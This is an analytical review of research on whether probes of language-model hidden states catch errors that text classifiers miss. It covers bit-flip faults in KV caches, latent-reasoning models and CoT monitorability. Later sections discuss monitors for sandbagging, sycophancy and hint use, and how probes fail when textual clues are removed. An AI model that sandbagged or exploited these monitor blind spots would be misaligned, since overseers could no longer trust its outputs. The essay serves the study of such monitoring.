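A probe could beat every text classifier even if the language model has no privileged knowledge of its own correctness, because the model's hidden states may represent the question better than the classifiers do. To test for privileged knowledge, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's mistakes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If models had privileged knowledge, each should predict its own mistakes better than the other could.

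When the two models had both the question and the answer, Qwen was better at predicting both models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's broader knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. When they removed the answers to make knowing the correct one less of an advantage, the two models did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for Qwen.

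This tie in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama answers correctly about 78% of the time, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as either of the two models being compared. Their AUROCs might still have differed.

The second part of the study provides better evidence for text. Xiao and colleagues built a text-only baseline by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models, each labelled right or wrong and paired with the question and the model's name. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's own answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.865 and 0.811. Training on other models' answers therefore helped, which suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

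These scores are well above what the models achieved by judging their own answers. The probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.807, and Gemma's had 0.707. But the models had no training for this judgement, while the text-only baseline had tens of thousands of labelled examples. A probe trained on Llama's hidden states might have done better and would have been the more informative comparison.

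### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that testing on all questions can hide privileged knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The three models they compared, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreed in correctness on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B are each right half the time, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. A probe on B's hidden states predicts perfectly when B will be wrong, but uses no information from A. When used to predict A's mistakes, it flags 80% of A's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, so its AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80. A probe on A's own hidden states would have to score above 0.80 to show that it uses information specific to A.

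To avoid this, Ashuach and colleagues test the probes only where the models disagree:

1. Record the hidden states of all the models at the end of each question.
2. Train one probe on A's hidden states to predict whether A will be right, and train others to predict the same thing from the hidden states of the other models.
3. Keep only the test questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.
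4. Subtract the best outside probe's AUROC from that of A's own probe.

The training data still include all the questions. If they contained only disagreements, B would be right whenever A was wrong, and a probe on B's hidden states could learn to reverse B's signal.

The table shows how far a model's own probe leads at the best layers. Each range covers the three models. One of the outside probes is on the larger Qwen3-32B, which makes the comparison harder for a model's own probe.

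| Questions | Disagreements per pair of models | Lead on all questions | Lead on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | 805–973 | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.033 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 1,588–2,320 | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.030 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 1,592–1,802 | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.042 |
| MATH | 2,519–2,967 | −0.010 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (school mathematics) | 142–216 | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to −0.090 |

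Across all questions, only Gemma's own probe had a clear lead, and only on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On disagreements about facts, each model's own probe led on all three collections, and eight of the nine leads were statistically clear. Mathematics showed no such advantage. The lead on facts was close to zero in the early layers and appeared from about the 10th to 15th layer onward, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory.

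The effect is small. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, but this is a share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The published figures imply that on these disagreements, a model's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.59, and the best outside probe about 0.48 to 0.55. Even the model's own probe would therefore detect errors on such questions only slightly better than chance.

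The design also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example with models A and B, B is right on every disagreement where A is wrong, so the probe that scored 0.80 on all questions ranks every pair in the wrong order and scores 0 on the disagreements. Part of the lead may therefore come from the outside model's signal being reversed on these questions, which makes the size of the lead hard to interpret. Even a reversed signal would support the main conclusion, because it would mean that hidden states reflect something specific to the model that computed them. A text classifier trained on A's labels would be a better comparison on the same questions, because it gives no answers of its own.

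### What explains the different results

The table lists the main comparisons. "Text" is the score of the text classifier or other baseline, and the last column gives a 95% interval where the study reports one.

| Study and data | Compared with | Text | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | TF-IDF on the question | 0.761 | 0.845 | +0.084 |
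| Lugoloobi and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | TF-IDF on the question | 0.568 | 0.784 | +0.216 |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | TF-IDF on the first step | 0.590 | 0.787 | +0.197 |
| Afzal and colleagues, olympiad problems, Llama 3.1 8B | BERT on the question | 69.1% | 76.4% | +7.3 points |
| Afzal and colleagues, school exercises, Mistral 7B | BERT on the question | 65.5% | 67.1% | +1.6 points |
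| *Operational Proto-Introspection*, first logic set | TF-IDF on the same tokens | 0.641 | 0.758 | +0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection*, first logic set | DeBERTa on the same tokens | 0.770 | 0.758 | −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection*, second logic set | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 (both together) | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
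| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU, Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B given the question | 78.2% | 77.6% (Llama itself) | −0.6 points |
| Ashuach and colleagues, disagreements on facts | Best probe on another model | 0.48–0.55 | 0.53–0.59 | +0.030 to +0.081 |

Only the two rows on the first logic set are directly comparable, because they use the same answers, labels and probe. The percentages are accuracies and the other figures are AUROCs. Scores taken before the model writes anything can't be compared with scores taken after the first step. The row for the second logic set gives the gain over the baseline, while the other rows compare two separate detectors. The AUROCs in the last row are low because Ashuach and colleagues chose questions that are hard to predict.

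The strength of the text classifier explains much of the disagreement. Hidden states show clear gains only over TF-IDF or a BERT classifier that sometimes does no better than chance, and on the first logic set, replacing TF-IDF with DeBERTa removed the gain. Classifier strength also reconciles the two results on MATH. Lugoloobi and colleagues find that a probe beats TF-IDF there by 0.06 to 0.08, while Ashuach and colleagues find that another model's hidden states do as well as the model's own. These findings would both be true if hidden states represent how hard a problem is in general, which word counts don't capture well but any capable language model's hidden states do.

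Question difficulty also explains part of what hidden states add. On the second logic set, they added 0.153 to token probabilities alone, but only 0.053 once the baseline also had the question features. Difficulty for people doesn't explain all of it, though. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, and found that the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the ratings did at every reasoning setting. Those ratings measure what is hard for students, so the probe may still have been measuring what is hard for language models in general.

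Yuan and colleagues held difficulty fixed by comparing several attempts at the same problem, using the probe on the finished solutions. For three of four models, the probe's error score was 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts than for right ones, but for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was only 0.13. For a fifth model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the score was slightly lower for wrong attempts. Each result comes from 13 to 24 problems. The mistakes also appear in the text of the finished solutions, so a good text classifier might have found them too.

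How much hidden states add also depends on the subject of the questions. The text of a factual question may not show whether a model has memorised the answer, because that depends on its training data, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. An earlier probe fitted on trivia questions transferred well to other sets of factual questions, but Lugoloobi and colleagues note that it reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

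Much of the probes' signal on factual questions seems to come from how familiar the model is with the names in them. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. The probes kept 75% of their above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 54% on Mintaka, but fell to chance on GSM1K. A TF-IDF classifier gets the same names, but it can learn only about those that appear in its training data. Hidden states may also reflect how familiar the model is with names missing from that data.

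Small test sets account for some of the remaining disagreement. The large negative leads on GSM1K come from 142 to 216 questions, where an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. Taking the best of several outside probes also inflates the outside score by chance, especially in small samples. MATH has more than 2,500 disagreements per pair of models, so sample size can't explain why a model's own probe has no advantage there.

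The results on the logic questions can be used to estimate how many wrong answers a study needs to detect a small gain. The gain of 0.053 on the second set came from a test with 59 wrong answers, and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.029. A study needs a standard error of about 0.018 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of wrong answers, this takes about 59 × (0.029 ÷ 0.018)², or roughly 155 wrong answers. For a gain of 0.014, the same calculation gives about 2,000.

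## Errors caused by internal state that the text does not show

When a language model runs normally, its weights and the text determine its hidden states, so a better text classifier might catch an error that a simpler one misses. But a wrong answer can also come from something outside the text, such as a damaged number in the computer's memory. These errors are harder to detect from the text because it may contain no trace of what went wrong.

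### When the text is enough but the classifier is not

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a task in which the text always contains the information needed to solve it. An AI agent works with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked, and has to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. The first message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches the lock on a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether that file is now locked. A reader can work this out by counting the switches, since an odd number reverses a lock and an even number restores it. A program that replays the history recovers every lock state.

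A TF-IDF classifier and probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B did much worse at the same task. TF-IDF had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and the probes 0.79, compared with 0.5 for a constant guess. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the misclassified cases depend on something hidden, even though the text determines all of them.

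The current lock depends on the combination of the starting value and the number of switches, so TF-IDF fails here for the same reason that it can't match "27th" with "Taft". Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories in which a file starts locked in one and unlocked in the other, and its lock is then switched once in each. TF-IDF never ranked these pairs correctly, presumably because it had learned that a file described as locked usually is locked. The probes had trouble too, with scores of 0.83 to 0.97 for files whose stated lock was still current but 0.47 to 0.69 after an odd number of switches.

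These scores are for predicting a lock, not a wrong answer. But the history also determines whether each of the agent's commands breaks the rule. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke it in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, and the replay program could have flagged every case. Most of these violations could be recognized without counting. Of 112 violations involving log files, 106 concerned a file whose last stated value was "locked" and whose lock had not changed since.

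### When the text contains no information about the error

If whether an answer is wrong is independent of the text, a text-only baseline gives wrong answers the same distribution of scores as right ones, because it computes its scores from the text alone. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any text classifier, no matter how large it is or how much data it was trained on.

Correctness is rarely completely independent of the text when the baseline gets both the question and the answer. "Theodore Roosevelt" is the wrong answer to the question about the 27th president, whatever happened inside the model. But if the baseline gets only the question, or a reasoning trace that stops before the answer, the same text can precede both right and wrong answers. The correct label can also depend on something outside the text, as in the comparison of models with different training cutoffs.

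More often the text does differ, but the classifier can't use the difference, as when a fault changes 1969 to 1968 and the classifier hasn't learned which year is correct.

In practice, only some errors are likely to be hidden in this way. Suppose that a share *q* of the wrong answers have the same distribution of text scores as right answers, and that the baseline has an AUROC of *a* on the other errors. A randomly drawn wrong answer is hidden with probability *q*, and the baseline then ranks it above a right answer half the time. Therefore

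AUROC = (1 − q)a + 0.5q.

With *a* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.4, this gives 0.51 + 0.20 = 0.71. Even if the baseline ranked all the other errors perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.80.

Recall also falls. The monitor in the first section flagged 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 40% of the errors have the same scores as right answers, it flags only 10% of those errors, and its recall drops from 60% to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. Among the 1,000 answers in that example, it would flag 40 wrong answers and the same 90 right ones, so precision would fall from 40% to 31%.

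Researchers can't use the formula in reverse to estimate how many errors have a hidden cause. An AUROC of 0.71 could mean that *q* is 0.4, or that the baseline is mediocre on all errors. To measure *q*, a researcher has to know which errors had a hidden cause, and the easiest way to know is to cause the errors deliberately.

The formula also assumes that the hidden errors are spread over questions in the same way as right answers. If they fall mostly on hard questions, a baseline that detects hard questions will rank these errors above most right answers. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes a higher value, *b*. With *b* = 0.75, the AUROC in the example is 0.51 + 0.30 = 0.81, even though the text contains no information about the fault.

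### A signal that only the hidden states contain

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, created a label that no text classifier could predict better than chance. They added the same random vector to the hidden state of Qwen3-14B each time, at the token that holds the model's answer, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They randomly made the vector positive or negative, and the monitor had to predict which. Since the sign was independent of the text, a text-only baseline would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

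Each monitor was a small set of extra weights inside the model that took effect only after the exchange ended. The researchers then asked the model whether the sign had been positive, and trained the extra weights to answer correctly from the stored hidden states. The monitors learned to identify the sign.

This shows that hidden states can contain a detectable signal that is missing from the text. But it is an easy case, because the vector was the same every time and the monitor had labelled examples of both signs. A hardware fault could change any number in the model's memory, and detecting the sign of a vector is not the same as detecting a wrong answer.

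The main experiments by Oldfield and colleagues suggest that internal state missing from the text matters little in normal runs. The monitors predicted whether a model would have answered differently without a user's hint, which is a form of sycophancy. Some monitors used the hidden states from the original exchange. Others used hidden states from processing the exchange again after it was pasted into a single message, preceded by a new system prompt, or paraphrased. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original states, 0.95 with both versions that kept the exact text, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across four models, the original states beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC.

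Oldfield and colleagues also compared the states from the live run with states they recomputed by replaying the recorded text. Monitors trained on either did almost equally well, as one would expect if nothing outside the text had affected the run.

The original states helped more on examples where a light paraphrase changed whether the model's answer depended on the hint. Most of the damage from hardware faults occurs in cases where the model's behaviour is similarly sensitive to small changes.

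### Hardware faults that ruin the text

The first work on detecting hardware faults from text, *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Conde and colleagues, 2024), tested two fairly small models, T5 for summarising news and OPUS-MT for translation. It simulated a fault by flipping one bit in one of the model's weights. A classifier used linguistic features of the output to decide whether a fault had occurred. The classifier was over 90% accurate for both models and needed no access to their internals. When it detected a fault, the system could reload the weights and run the input again.

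The detector worked because the serious faults produced abnormal text. In T5, most of the damage came from flips in the upper bits of the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its size. A flip from 0 to 1 in the highest exponent bit could make the model produce the same unrelated summary for every article. Flips in the next three bits led to irrelevant summaries that varied with the input, and flips in the fifth led to grammatical errors. Zhu and colleagues called these five the critical bits. The model's summaries contained 41% of the words in the reference summaries without a fault, and between 3% and 31% after a flip in a critical bit.

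A detector of this kind can't find a fault that leaves the text fluent. In the summarising model, flips in the other bits did little harm to the average summary, but a small average change can still include a few wrong answers.

### Hardware faults that leave the text fluent

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) examines a different part of the memory, the cache where a model stores some of the numbers computed for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Many requests to a company's chatbot begin with the same instructions, and vLLM, a popular program for running language models, keeps only one copy of the cached numbers for that shared beginning. A flipped bit in that copy can affect every later request that uses it.

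Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in this cache with software, using Qwen3-8B. Each cached number has 16 bits, and they ran 150 trials for each bit position. They classed a trial as a collapse if every response changed and the new responses had almost nothing in common with the originals. The table gives results for six of these positions.

| Flipped bit | Average share of responses that changed | Trials that collapsed |
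|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| 6 (highest mantissa bit) | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| 12 (exponent) | 56.9% | 24 of 150 |
| 13 (exponent) | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| 14 (highest exponent bit) | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |
| 15 (sign) | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |

Flipping bit 14 can multiply a number by 2 to the power of 128, and the model then often repeats meaningless sequences of words. Simple text checks can catch this repetition. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, however, fewer than 1% of trials ended this way, and the changed responses were nearly always fluent. One response, for example, suggested labeling a model of an atom "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium".

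That change is harmless, since oxygen is as good an example as helium. The study counted changed responses but didn't check whether they were wrong. It also found that the damaged cache kept changing responses at about the same rate over 100 further requests, while requests with a different shared beginning were unaffected.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, then measured how many of the changed responses were wrong. They flipped bit 6 or bit 15 in 30 randomly chosen numbers and looked at questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip. The results for the two bits were similar. These are the rates for bit 6:

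| Task | Changed, per 1,000 correct responses | Became wrong, per 1,000 | Share of changes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 130 | 2.9 | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 640 | 38 | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 5.3 | 3.1 | 59% |

On TriviaQA, 59% of the changed responses went from right to wrong, with a 95% interval of 40% to 76%. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the figure fell to 47%, because the automatic scoring had rejected answers such as "Tamar River" where the reference was "Tamar". A short answer can't change much without becoming a different answer, whereas a program can be written in many correct ways. These percentages cover only the responses that changed. A flip rarely changed a TriviaQA answer, and flips caused far more errors on MMLU-Pro than on TriviaQA.

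### Predicting which questions are vulnerable

The errors were concentrated on questions the model was already prone to get wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question from the model without any fault, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, fragile questions made up 11% of the tests but accounted for all 204 errors caused by flips of bit 6. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half of the tests and accounted for 627 of the 659 errors.

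A detector can therefore have a high AUROC for these errors without detecting the fault. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that the model answers correctly in a normal run, about 110 are fragile. A flip makes about 3 of the 1,000 answers wrong, all among the 110. A monitor that flags every fragile question catches all 3 errors and wrongly flags about 107 of the 997 answers that remain correct, so its AUROC is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.107) = 0.95. But it would flag the same questions if the memory were intact, and its precision for errors caused by the flip is below 3%.

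A text-only baseline might do some of this, but Yamamoto and Matsuura found fragile questions by repeated sampling and didn't test a text classifier. The question-only classifiers covered in earlier sections vary so much that one can't assume they would do nearly as well.

A question-only baseline also gives a question the same score with and without the fault, so it can't identify the run in which the fault occurred, though it may identify a vulnerable question.

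### Detecting the wrong answer or detecting the fault

Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cache and not rely on monitoring outputs, because the harmful responses look like ordinary errors. This is a good argument about detecting the fault, but it supports a less pessimistic conclusion about detecting wrong answers. If flip-induced errors look like ordinary errors, a text-only baseline should catch both about equally often. The formula with 0.5 applies only if flip-induced errors look like right answers.

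Some of the harmful responses were easy to recognise from the text. On MMLU-Pro, 303 of the 659 lacked the required closing tag, so a format check would flag nearly half of them. In another test, the model had instructions to refuse medical questions. After some flips, it still began with a refusal but then added a medical claim, for example that a stiff neck could come from a pillow. A language model given the instructions and the response could detect this contradiction. However, all these violations came from two of the 100 questions, too few to estimate a general rate.

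A large language model that has learned the right answer to a trivia question could catch a fluent wrong answer, even though the text doesn't reveal what caused the error.

The cause of an error determines how to fix it. If an operator treats each bad answer as an ordinary mistake, the damaged cache stays in use and produces more of them. In their first study, Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a more direct check. The system computes a checksum, a short code derived from all the cached numbers, and computes it again before each use. If the two codes differ, the system discards the cache and rebuilds it from the text. In a test, this check caught all 120 flips and raised no false alarms. The slowdown was too small to measure when the system handled one request at a time, but could be larger on busier systems.

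A checksum can only detect changes to stored numbers after the system saved them. If the model computed the wrong numbers, their checksum will still match.

Nobody has shown that an attacker can physically carry out the whole attack on a shared cache, and the maintainers of vLLM declined a proposed fix because they considered the threat implausible. Many graphics cards can correct or detect most memory errors. These studies show what a flip could do but not how often it happens, so they provide no estimate of *q* for a real system.

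Internal state can also change a response without any fault, though the effect is milder. Systems process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations. In the second study, changing the batches altered 11% of the responses to programming questions but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it made 1.5% of the responses wrong, compared with 3.8% for flipping bit 6.

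### Models that reason in vectors

Some newer models reason in vectors and write only the final answer. This is faster, but a text monitor can check only the question and the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared two such models, CODI and SIM-CoT, with one that reasons in words and one that answers directly. All four were based on the same Llama model with about a billion parameters.

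The monitors predicted whether the model had relied on a hint in the question. A case counted as positive if adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hint was always correct, so every positive case was a right answer, and the scores don't directly measure how well the monitors detect wrong ones. They do show how well a monitor works when the reasoning isn't in the text. The researchers also trained the models to use hints, so the models did not develop this behavior on their own.

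The AUROCs below are derived from the published results. The text monitor is a fine-tuned language model that takes as input the text written by the model being checked, and the probe uses that model's hidden states at the answer.

| How the model reasons | Maths: text | Maths: probe | Everyday questions: text | Everyday questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
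| In vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No intermediate reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

On school mathematics, the text monitor matched the probe when the model wrote out its reasoning, but scored about 0.09 lower than the probe when the model reasoned in vectors. In the written reasoning, the model calculated one number and then gave another in 79% of positive cases and 4% of negative ones, so the text often showed that it had used the hint. On everyday questions, the reasoning conflicted with the answer in only 26% of positive cases, because the model could easily find a plausible argument for the hinted answer. The text monitor scored 0.68 on these questions, the lowest score in the table, even though the model had written out its reasoning.

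Ferreira and colleagues tested how much the text monitor relied on these conflicts by replacing the reasoning in positive cases with reasoning from random examples. The monitor's AUROC on everyday questions rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

They also tried to translate the vectors into words. One method finds the words each vector would make the model most likely to write. On mathematics, a monitor given these words did about as well as one given written reasoning, because the words often included numbers from the calculation. On everyday questions, the words were mostly unreadable and didn't help. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to turn its vectors into reasoning steps, but the decoder's output didn't improve the monitor on either task.

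The probe was not reliably better on new data. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53 for SIM-CoT on another collection of everyday questions, but by at most 0.05 on a new collection of mathematics problems.

A reader can't see these models' reasoning, but it still depends on the text. The models were set to always choose the most likely next word, so in a normal run the same question produces the same vectors. The effect of a bit flip, however, can't be reproduced from the original text alone.

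### Probes can depend on the text too

A probe trained to detect errors that the text doesn't reveal may still miss them. If it has learned to rely on clues in the wording, it will fail on the same errors that a text-only baseline can't catch.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports this problem for the related targets of sycophancy, bias, and sandbagging (a model deliberately performing worse than it can). Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions to behave that way or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. Probes also did worse on models trained to show bias or sandbagging without putting it into words. They scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in ordinary tests that kept the textual evidence.

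Sandbagging is the most relevant of the three because a model that sandbags gives wrong answers it could have avoided. An AUROC of 0.51 means that the linear probe detected it barely better than chance. A different kind of probe might do better, and some of the difference could come from comparing specially trained models with others. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a probe will keep working when the text no longer helps detect errors.

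*The Illusion of Intent* describes an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted malice. This means that in more than 90% of pairs of one malicious and one benign request, the probes ranked the benign request as more malicious.

A wrong-answer probe can beat a text-only baseline overall and still do no better than chance on errors that the text does not show. Suppose that 40% of errors are hidden in this way, and that on the other errors the baseline has an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe has 0.90. If both have an AUROC of 0.50 on the hidden errors, their overall scores are 0.71 and 0.74. The probe's lead comes entirely from errors that the text already reveals. If the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the hidden errors, its overall score would be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86.

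To tell these cases apart, researchers could test a probe on pairs of runs at a point where their text is still identical. They would run each question once normally and once with a flipped bit in the cache, and keep the pairs in which only the second answer is wrong. They would then record the hidden states before the first word that differs. A text-only baseline would give both runs in a pair the same score, so any reliable probe score above 0.5 must come from the hidden states.

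The test should use different questions and different flipped bits from the training data, since a probe could otherwise memorise the effect of a particular flip. It should also include flips that leave the answer correct. Otherwise the probe might learn only to detect that the cache has changed, which a checksum can already do, and flag the many answers that are still correct after a flip.
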